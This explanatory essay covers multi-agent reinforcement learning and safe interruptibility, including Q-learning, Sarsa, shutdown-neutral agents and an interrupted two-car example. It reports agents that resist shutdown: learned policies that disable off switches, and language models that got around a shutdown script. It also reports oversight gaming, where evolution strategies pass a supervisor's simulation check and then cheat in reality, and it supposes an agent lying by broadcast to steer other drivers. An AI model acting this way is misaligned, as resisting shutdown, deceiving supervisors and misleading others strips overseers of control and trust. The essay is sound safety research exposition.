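# Learning agents that affect one another's learning, and what this does to safety guarantees

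## What changes when several agents learn at once

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of the theory concerns a single learning agent (a program that changes how it acts based on its experience or on what others show it) in an environment whose rules stay the same. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with several learning agents in one environment, such as cars on the same roads, shops that set prices in the same market, or robots in the same warehouse. The agents all learn at the same time, and each one's actions change the conditions under which the others learn.

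This matters for safety because guarantees about learning agents depend on assumptions about their environment. Proofs that an agent will settle on the best behaviour, or that an operator's interruptions will not distort what it learns, usually assume that the environment does not change. A second learner makes that assumption false, so the proof no longer supports its conclusion, although the conclusion may still hold.

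### One learner in a fixed environment

In the standard model, at each step the agent observes a state s, a description of its current situation, and takes an action a. The environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A good policy collects a large total reward over time, where a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

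Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the best-known ways to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. That number, the Q-value Q(s, a), is a running estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects the one entry it has just tested:

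Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_b Q(s′, b))

The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b available in the next state. The second bracket adds the reward the agent has just received to the discounted estimate of the best return that can follow. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this new estimate, so at α = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way.

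An agent that always took its highest-rated action might never discover that another was better. Learning agents therefore occasionally take a random action, with a probability called the exploration rate.

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the table converges to the true values of the best policy with probability 1. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and an unlimited number of trials of every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can recover from any bad start, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that noise averages out. The paper's description of the problem, which precedes the theorem, also assumes that the average reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the next state follows from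 them with fixed probabilities.

### A neighbour that learns

In the single-agent model, any other agent is part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, objected that a stationary environment cannot include a second adaptive agent, and proposed the Markov game instead. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and one reward function per agent. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents. Each agent's reward also depends on the joint action. A Markov game with only one agent is the same as the single-agent model.

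A little algebra locates the trouble. Take one agent, and write u for the combined actions of all the others, π(u | s) for the probability that they take u in state s, and T(s′ | s, a, u) for the game's transition rule. The agent then faces these transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ π(u | s) · T(s′ | s, a, u)

Its average rewards are weighted sums of the same form. If the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones, then π and P are constant and single-agent methods suffice, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. If the others learn, their updates change π and therefore P, although T, which describes how the game itself works, stays the same. This is called non-stationarity.

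Suppose a navigation agent chooses between two routes to work each morning. Route A takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of other cars on it, and route B always takes 20 minutes. While the agent gathers its experience, x is 0.2, so A takes 14 minutes. With each minute counted as a reward of −1, the Q-values settle at −14 for A and −20 for B, and the agent picks A. But the agents in the other cars have learned from the same traffic and pick A too, so x rises to 0.8 and A now takes 26 minutes. The agent's records of 14-minute trips are accurate, but they no longer predict how long A takes.

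How long the mistake lasts depends on the learning rate. With α constant at 0.1, seven trips of 26 minutes are enough to push the value of A below that of B. If α instead falls as one over the number of trips, which satisfies both of the conditions on sums, the Q-value is the plain average of all trips so far. After 100 trips of 14 minutes, the agent needs another 100 trips of 26 minutes before its Q-values for the two routes are equal. The shrinking learning rate that ensures convergence in a fixed environment therefore slows the agent's adaptation when the environment changes.

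Meanwhile the other agents also learn that A is slow and gradually return to B. A empties, and the values are out of date again, this time in the opposite direction. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same cycle in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where each player learns to beat the other's favourite move and so gives the other a reason to change it. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the drift comes from the structured learning of the other agents. An agent therefore can't average it away as it could with noise. In the example, traffic got worse for the driver because the other agents responded to the same 14-minute trips.

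Drivers may stop switching at x = 0.5, where both routes take 20 minutes. If there are enough cars that one more makes no difference, no driver gains by changing routes. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It need not be a good outcome. If only a quarter of the cars took A, the average trip would last 18.75 minutes instead of 20, but every driver on B would then have a reason to switch to A. Convergence to an equilibrium is also generally not guaranteed, even in simple games, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

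Learning can succeed in practice without the guarantee, and Littman's own experiment shows both success and failure. He built a soccer game on a four-by-five grid and trained two Q-learning agents against each other for a million steps, a procedure he described as mathematically unjustified. One of the resulting policies won 99.5 percent of its completed games against a random player and 76.3 percent against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The policy won none of about 1,200 games against this challenger. Policies from minimax-Q, his algorithm for playing well against the worst possible opponent, won 35 to 37.5 percent against challengers trained to beat them.

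Littman attributed the collapse largely to Q-learning producing deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect block. Non-stationarity is therefore not the whole explanation. The result still shows that certifying a policy by its record against existing opponents is risky, because an opponent that learns later may defeat it.

### Watching what the others do

If the problem is that the other agents' actions are hidden inside the environment, an obvious remedy is to have each agent account for those actions explicitly. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished independent learners from joint action learners, and the field still uses these terms. An independent learner learns values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint action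 learner learns a value for each combination of all the agents' actions.

An independent learner needs to observe only the state, its own action and its own reward. A joint action learner must also observe exactly what every other agent did at every step. This is hard on a road and may be impossible among competing firms.

A joint action learner also needs a much larger table than an independent learner. With 4 agents and 5 actions per agent, a joint action learner keeps 5⁴ = 625 entries for each state, while an independent learner keeps 5. With 10 agents, the joint table has nearly 9.8 million entries per state, and the independent one still has 5. This exponential growth is the usual objection to joint learning, though *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that the number of joint actions doesn't grow if designers divide a fixed set of decisions among more agents.

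In a one-step problem like the choice of route, the entries in the larger table stay correct whatever the other agents learn. Taking A when 80 percent of the others take A always takes 26 minutes. Only the agent's forecast of what the others will do goes out of date. An independent learner doesn't keep its values separate from what it expects the others to do. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, its Q-values are averages over whatever the other agents did during training, so a change in their behaviour makes the values themselves wrong.

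A joint action learner still has to forecast its partner's actions. Claus and Boutilier's learners did this by counting how often the partner had taken each action, then weighted the joint values by those frequencies. In a game where two agents earned 10 for matching choices and nothing otherwise, both independent and joint action learners coordinated quickly over 100 trials, and the joint action learners did only somewhat better. The difference was small because averaging joint values over the partner's past behaviour gives results close to what an independent learner estimates directly.

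Their penalty game is more worrying. Each agent has three actions. Two of the matching pairs give a reward of 10, but both agents are penalized if one picks the first of these good actions and the other picks the second. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the partner is still exploring at random. Either good action then averages (10 + 0 − 100) / 3 = −30, so both agents learn to choose the remaining action, which gives little reward but is never penalized, and they keep choosing it after the exploration ends. Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that both independent and joint action learners would converge to this poorer equilibrium when the penalty is that large.

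Independent learners are still common. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) lists scalability, robustness and faster convergence among their potential advantages, and *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) notes that they are often competitive when deep neural networks replace the tables. But agents that score well may depend on the particular partners they trained with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested for this by repeating the same two-player training run several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairing player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. On a small map of a laser-tag game, independent learners lost about 34 percent of their reward when they played with a partner from a different run. In two other games, where the players had little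 need to coordinate, there was no such loss. The problem therefore depends on the task, and testing agents only with their original partners will not reveal it.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort responses to non-stationarity into five levels of sophistication. An algorithm can ignore the other agents, as an independent learner does. It can forget old experience, which is roughly what a constant learning rate achieves. It can prepare for one class of opponent, such as the worst-case opponent in minimax-Q. It can learn a model of each opponent from its behaviour. At the highest level, it reasons about opponents that are themselves modelling it. Each level assumes something about how the other agents change, and any guarantee it provides depends on that assumption.

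### Three channels between learners

In the examples so far, agents affect one another's learning through rewards and transitions. The other cars lengthen the trip, and the longer trip changes the Q-value. This can happen even if the agents don't communicate or know that other agents exist. Encrypting every message between the cars would not prevent it, because the effect comes from congestion.

Agents can also depend on one another through shared data or gradients. Suppose the cars upload their trips to a common log and all learn from it. An agent that has never driven route A then learns a value for it from other agents' trips. The agents may also train a single model together. Each uses its own trips to compute a gradient, a vector that specifies how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce its error, and a server combines the gradients into one update. Hospitals in different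 countries could train a diagnostic model this way even if they share no patients and their actions don't affect one another's rewards. What each hospital learns would still depend on the others' data.

A contributor to such a system may be broken or hostile. The standard way to model the worst case comes from distributed computing, the study of machines that must work together correctly even when some of them fail. In that field, a Byzantine participant is a member of the system that may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members. El Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the term for human operators who interrupt an agent in the worst possible way.

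The remaining channel is messages or observed behaviour. An agent may read "A is jammed" and take B without having made a slow trip on A itself, or it may follow the car in front. In both cases it relies on what another agent says or does, and that may change as the other agent learns.

The channels affect one another. A false message changes where cars go, which changes travel times. The shared log records those times accurately, so a safeguard that checks the log for false entries would find none.

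### Incentives, and what an analysis of one agent holds fixed

A learning agent's incentives are what its learning process pushes it towards. If an update raises the value of an action because a certain result tends to follow, the agent has an incentive to bring about that result. This doesn't imply that the agent wants or intends the result, or that the designer foresaw it.

To work out an agent's incentives, an analyst has to decide what the agent's actions can affect. A single-agent analysis holds the transition law P and the reward law fixed, which also fixes the other agents' policies, since they are part of P. It usually also assumes that the training data come from the agent's own experience, and that a message is just another observation of the environment, like a temperature reading. These simplifications are reasonable when the agent really is alone, but with them the analysis can't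 find any incentive to change the things it holds fixed.

Suppose the navigation agent can broadcast, before setting out, that route A is jammed. An analysis that fixes the other agents' behaviour at x = 0.8 would show no incentive to lie, because A takes 26 minutes with or without the broadcast. But if the other agents respond to messages, most of them switch to B, x falls to 0.2, and A takes 14 minutes, six less than B. Q-learning then raises the estimated value of broadcasting because a short trip followed it. The agent needs no model of the other drivers to learn this, and an independent learner would pick up the habit as readily as any other, at least until the other agents learned to ignore the warnings.

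## Interrupting one learner: what the single-agent analysis promises

An operator supervising a learning robot will sometimes have to override it, for example by braking before it hits something. The robot keeps learning during the override. If it receives less reward whenever the operator steps in, it may learn to avoid the places where this happens, or to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning rules that give an agent no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They assumed that the reward function describes the task correctly, so that any distortion comes from the interruptions alone.

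Their example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. The designers want it to fetch boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors even though the reward for bringing in a box hasn't changed.

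### The interruption scheme and the definition

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. The environment stays the same, and the robot's records look as if it had decided to go back inside. Their scheme has three parts. The function I(s) sets whether an interruption should start in state s, for instance because the robot is near a cliff or has received a signal from a remote control. The interruption policy π_INT dictates the actions that follow, such as stopping or stepping back. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption actually takes effect. If π is the robot's own policy, it performs action a in state s with probability

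θ I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) · π(a | s)

The limit θ allows the robot to explore. If the operator's command always took effect in some state, the robot would never learn the value of its other actions in that state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise towards 1 as the robot learns.

They call a policy safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some such schedule for θ under which the policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. The test compares the discounted reward the policy would collect from any moment in the robot's interrupted history, if nobody interrupted it again, with what the best possible policy would collect from the same point. The strong version of the definition requires the gap between them to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

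A safely interruptible agent does not always earn as much as possible. A robot that maximized its reward in the rainy country would sort boxes, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that the policy with the highest reward under interruption is in general not safely interruptible. In their counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent has two options. The first pays 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. The second pays 1 at every step, for a total of 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where, with probability θ, the operator forces an action that pays nothing. Once θ reaches 0.5, the second option is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account chooses the first. A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing the second, because it would be worth more without interruptions.

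### Why Q-learning ignores the operator and Sarsa does not

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs from Q-learning in one term of the update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one.

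In the warehouse example, suppose each day is a separate episode that ends when the robot sorts, delivers a box or returns empty-handed. Outside, it can carry a box (reward 1) or return (reward 0). The discount factor is 0.9, the operator forces a return on half of the trips, and the exploration rate has fallen almost to zero.

With Q-learning, the value of carrying settles at 1 and the value of returning at 0. The interruptions make the robot update the value of returning more often and the value of carrying less often, but they don't change the reward that follows either action. When the robot updates the value of going outside, it adds the immediate reward of 0 to 0.9 times the larger of those two values. The result is 0.9 whether or not it rains, because the formula doesn't include what the operator did next. Since 0.9 is more than 0.6, the robot goes out.

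With Sarsa, the update after a dry trip uses the value of carrying and gives 0.9, while the update after a rainy trip uses the value of returning and gives 0. The average is 0.45, so the robot stays inside. More generally, if the operator interrupts a share p of the trips, Sarsa's value for going outside is 0.9 (1 − p), and the robot stops working outside once p exceeds one third. Sarsa's 0.45 is a correct forecast of what the robot will earn. Q-learning's 0.9 is far too high because it leaves out the operator's interruptions, but this omission is also what makes Q-learning safe here.

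Sarsa needs only a small repair. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, draws the update's a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. Outside, that policy is to carry, so going outside is worth 0.9 on rainy days too. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa satisfy the strong definition, given enough exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak definition. They also warned that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

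### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is off-policy or on-policy doesn't predict whether an agent adapts to interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, had described off-policy methods as safe to interrupt and on-policy methods as unsafe, though it added that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy method safe.

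The modified-action Markov decision process extends the standard single-agent model with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the standard model, this probability is π(a | s). In the extended model, P_A can be any distribution over actions, so it can represent an operator's override, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

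Sarsa can be adapted to this model in two ways, because the next action in its update can be either the one the agent's policy chooses or the one that is executed. Virtual Sarsa uses the policy's choice, as Safe Sarsa does, and Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. Both are on-policy, but this difference changes what they learn. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores the modifications, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its policy gradually becomes greedy. Empirical Sarsa takes future modifications into account and avoids states where they reduce its reward, although in some environments it has no stable solution to converge to.

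Langlois and Everitt also studied evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that score well. These methods select policies only by total reward, so they favour any policy that avoids the modifications, whether by staying out of the states where they occur or by changing how the policy looks to a supervisor.

One of their experiments separates these behaviours. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and a flaw in the reward function adds 1 for cheating in either. Whenever the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The table shows what the agents learned in this test and in two small environments adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent can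 disable its off switch, and in the other it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Chosen setting | If in simulation | If in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | Yes | No |
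| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | Yes | No |

The simulation results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly ran into the supervisor's check. Empirical Sarsa went to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well under inspection and cheats when it matters. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

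As the whisky column shows, an agent that ignores an operator's override also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Designers can sometimes choose which modifications the agent ignores, because the result depends on what they record. Suppose the warehouse robot's log for rainy days listed "carry", the action the robot had chosen, followed by a reward of 0. The value of carrying would then settle at 0.5 and the value of going outside at 0.45, so Q-learning would keep the robot indoors, as Sarsa does. The proof for Q-learning therefore assumes that the log lists the action the operator imposed.

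### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorems describe the policy that the robot learns in the limit. Before that, interruptions can matter a good deal even with Q-learning. Suppose the robot already values sorting at 0.6, all its other entries are 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. It needs at least eleven deliveries before it values carrying at more than two thirds, the point at which it can start to value going outside more than sorting. Eleven deliveries take about 22 trips if the operator interrupts half of them, and about 1,100 if the operator interrupts 99 in 100. The robot has to make all of these trips through random exploration, because until then it prefers to stay in. A robot that stops learning after a month may never make enough deliveries to prefer going outside.

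The robot also has to keep exploring forever, including in states where the operator interrupts it, so θ can approach 1 but not reach it too soon. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, both the exploration rate and the chance that a stop command fails shrink as one over the square root of the number of visits to the state. Their product shrinks as one over the number of visits, which is just slow enough for the robot to try every action infinitely often. With the constants set to 1, one stop command in a hundred still fails after 10,000 visits. Another schedule uses the logarithm of total time, and about 7 percent of commands still fail after a million steps. Smaller constants reduce these failures but also slow exploration. Langlois and Everitt add that taking occasional random actions, the usual method, doesn't guarantee enough exploration once something can modify those actions.

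The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa further assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This holds if the operator carries the robot indoors for the night, but not if the operator switches it off for good or it falls off the cliff. The environment must also stay fixed. The rewards of 1 for carrying and 0 for returning don't change when the operator interrupts this robot, but they might if a second robot were learning in the same warehouse. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore wrote a separate definition for several agents.

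The guarantee is weakest for agents that plan. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weak version for an idealized planner that no computer could run, which can learn any deterministic computable environment. They presented it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But this planner works out the best policy for its model of the environment, and that model leaves out the interruptions because the planner's history records them as its own actions. A planner that knew about the operator would value a trip outside at 0.45. If it could disable the stop signal on the way by giving up less than 0.3 in reward, doing so and going out would beat sorting. The same reward-maximizing reasoning fails the definition in the counterexample with 0.9 a step.

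*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad warns against reading much into a single harmless task, and notes that researchers at DeepMind removed the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Theorems about Q-learning don't settle whether language models will resist shutdown, because they concern what an agent learns from past interruptions, and these models were responding to a written warning.

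### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Recent theory assumes that the agent knows it can be shut down and can plan around this. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), such an agent must shut down safely when someone activates its shutdown mechanism, must neither block nor force the activation, and must pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

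Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

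His example is a badly aligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10 percent chance of running longer and making 3. Resisting raises the chance of the longer run to 90 percent, but the effort reduces its output by 1 paperclip in either case, to 0 or 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. A POST agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so the POST agent allows it.

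The argument for this depends on a property that Thornley calls neutrality, which means that the agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely. He argues that a competent agent with no preference between lengths will be neutral, just as a customer with no favourite among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. A neutral agent won't resist shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same lengths possible, is at least as good for each length and is better for at least one.

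Thornley thinks this holds in almost all situations, because resisting uses up resources, but he describes exceptions. The agent might build its factory on top of the only off switch. Or it might treat resisting and surviving as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in the long run instead of 2. Resisting is then better for one length and worse for the other, and neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists. Thornley expects such cases to be manageable, for instance with several off switches.

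This covers the planner that Orseau and Armstrong's definition leaves out, but it doesn't replace their result. When the operator carries the warehouse robot in from the rain, the robot is back at work the next day, so the interruption doesn't shorten its trajectory. A neutral robot can still prefer an uninterrupted trajectory of the same length, and it may stay inside for the same reason Sarsa does. A proposal by Hudson (2025) is closer to the original aim. As *Towards Shutdownable Agents* summarizes it, Hudson changes the training problem so that agents act as if they could refuse shutdown requests without penalty, but accept them when they come.

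Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce neutrality, using a reward that shrinks each time an agent repeats a trajectory length. In October 2026 they replaced their results for language models after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused the earlier ones. In the new test, they asked four models, of 8 to 20 billion parameters, whether they would accept lower-quality work in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. A fully neutral model would never accept. Qwen3-14B accepted in 87 percent of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 68 percent after training for neutrality. For Gemma 4 12B, the shares were 98 and 93 percent. The effect was larger where the trade gained little, but most answers still favoured influencing the shutdown, and the questions were hypothetical.

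Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much value even when training succeeds. Sometimes an agent should run longer because it can do more good, but a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to get the extra time. In his grid example, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends the game and collects two coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as more coins become reachable in the extra time.

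Thornley answers that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, because an extended version of his rule adds up the results for each possible length without weighting them by probability. Suppose an agent can have $1 now or $3 later, but gets the $3 only if it is still running. If a dollar counts the same at either length, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would invest even if early shutdown were 99 percent likely, which would make the investment worth 3 cents on average.

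## Two cars: how interrupting one changes what the other learns

When an operator overrides one learning agent, another agent nearby may learn something wrong, even if nobody ever overrides that second agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn by reinforcement, earning a reward for making fast progress and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. If the passengers leave the controls alone, the cars learn to drive fast and keep a large gap.

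### A driver who becomes afraid to brake

Now suppose Adam often takes over and brakes, while Bob never touches the controls. Adam's braking slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore makes faster progress when it tailgates, and if the extra speed is worth more than the penalty for closeness, it learns to tailgate. Later there is snow on the road, and Adam's car is going too fast for the bends. He is afraid to brake with Bob's car so close, even though the designers gave him the brake for unforeseen situations like this.

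Occasional braking is enough to produce this result. Suppose Bob's car earns 10 for a stretch of road at full speed and 4 for a stretch on which Adam brakes, and loses 1 if it follows too closely. Without interruptions, keeping its distance earns 10 and tailgating earns 9. If Adam brakes on 30 percent of the stretches where he has room behind him, keeping its distance earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, while tailgating still earns 9 because Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close. Tailgating earns more whenever Adam brakes on more than one in six of the stretches where he has room.

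Bob's car only has to register that 9 is more than 8.2. It needs no model of Adam or his fears, although El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the cars as manipulating him. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) makes the general point that a group of agents can become hard to interrupt even though each agent alone is indifferent to interruptions, because one agent may gain from preventing another's interruption. El Mhamdi's co-author Hendrikx gives a looser version in EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* There the car behind adapts to each intervention and gets confused about when to brake, so it may end up too close or too slow.

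### Why a safe algorithm in each car does not help

Suppose both cars run Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong proved safe to interrupt when there is only one agent. Interruption works as intended in Adam's car. When he takes over, the log lists "brake" as the car's action, followed by the reward for braking, and the value of driving on does not change.

Adam's braking is not an action of Bob's car, so Bob's log doesn't record it. The log shows only that keeping a distance earned a reward of 10 on most stretches and 4 on the others. Under Q-learning, the value of keeping a distance settles around 8.2, which is lower than the value of tailgating, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

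In symbols, write b for the action of Bob's car, u for the action of Adam's car and π_A for the policy Adam's car has learned. Bob's car then faces these transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, b) = Σᵤ [θ I(s) · π_INT(u | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) · π_A(u | s)] · T(s′ | s, b, u)

The expression in square brackets is Orseau and Armstrong's formula for an interrupted policy. It describes the behaviour of Adam's car, which Q-learning can separate from the task, but for Bob's car it is part of the environment. Bob never interrupts his car, so it has no interruptions of its own to ignore, and tailgating is the best policy in the environment it faces. The single-agent guarantee doesn't prevent tailgating, because it ensures only that the car will find the best policy for that environment.

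### A definition without an optimal policy

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what an agent has learned with the best policy for the uninterrupted task. With several learners, there may be no such policy. For example, if two agents earn a reward only when they choose the same action, the best action for each depends on what the other does.

A Nash equilibrium might serve as the standard instead, but learners often don't reach one. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), researchers have shown convergence to equilibria for fully independent Q-learners only in certain two-player games, where the players' interests are opposed or shared, and not in games with more players.

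Learners with more information do better, though not always. In Nash-Q, a variant of Q-learning, each agent needs to know the other agents' actions and rewards, and it updates its values as if everyone will play an equilibrium from the next state on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports experiments by Hu and Wellman in a grid game with a single set of equilibrium values, where Nash-Q converged in every trial and independent Q-learning converged in 20 percent. In a game with three sets of equilibrium values, only 68 to 90 percent of trials converged. The survey concludes that no single algorithm both converges and learns rationally in all games.

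El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore looked at the individual steps of learning rather than where it ends. They call their property dynamic safe interruptibility because it preserves the dynamics of learning. It requires an exploration condition and an update condition to hold for every function I that triggers interruptions and every interruption policy π_INT.

The exploration condition requires a schedule for θ that rises towards 1 but still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. Formally, for every state s, action a and time T, there is a time t > T at which sₜ = s and aₜ = a.

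The update condition requires that no single learning step depend on θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect once something has triggered it. With m agents, and Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ for agent i's table of values at time t, the condition is

P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

for every agent, time, state, action and possible new table Q. In words, once we know all the current tables, the state and the action, learning how often interruptions take effect tells us nothing more about what the agent's next table will be. The action aₜ is whatever the agent's table has an entry for. That is the joint action for a joint action learner, and the agent's own action for an independent learner. The results for the two kinds of learner differ because of this.

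If the update condition holds, an agent learns the same thing from a given experience as it would if no agent could be interrupted. The tables also can't settle at values that would have been impossible without interruptions. But the condition doesn't determine which experiences the agents have. Interruptions can lead them into some states more often than others, so some table entries get more updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the agents more likely to reach one particular equilibrium when several exist.

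Dynamic safe interruptibility, as defined by El Mhamdi and colleagues, neither implies nor follows from Orseau and Armstrong's single-agent property. An agent that explores forever but never changes its table satisfies the dynamic definition even though it never finds a good policy, because the definition requires only that interruptions not distort learning. Conversely, a single Q-learner whose learning rate is slightly higher when θ is higher fails the dynamic definition's update condition, but its values can still converge to the correct ones, which is enough to satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition.

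### Learners that see every action

For joint action learners, the update condition follows from a modest requirement on the learning algorithm. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if the formula F that computes the new value does not contain θ, and if each recorded experience is independent of θ given the state, the joint action and the current tables.

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because each of its experiences includes the next action, which the operator may have imposed.

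The theorem is that joint action learners with a neutral rule are dynamically safely interruptible, provided that they explore enough. For the update condition, the proof splits the probability that an entry takes a new value q into two factors and adds up over all possible rewards r and next states s′:

P(new entry = q | Q, s, a, θ) = Σ P(F(s, a, r, s′, Q) = q | Q, s, a, r, s′, θ) · P(r, s′ | Q, s, a, θ)

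Here Q stands for all the agents' tables and a for the joint action. The factor containing F doesn't depend on θ because the rule is neutral. The other factor doesn't depend on θ because, in a Markov game, the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the joint action. An interruption can change the joint action, but not what follows from it.

In the two-car example, a joint action learner in Bob's car keeps four values instead of two:

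| Bob's car | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 10 | 4 |
| Tailgates | 9 | 3 |

If Adam starts braking twice as often, the car updates the "brakes" column more often, but the numbers in it stay the same.

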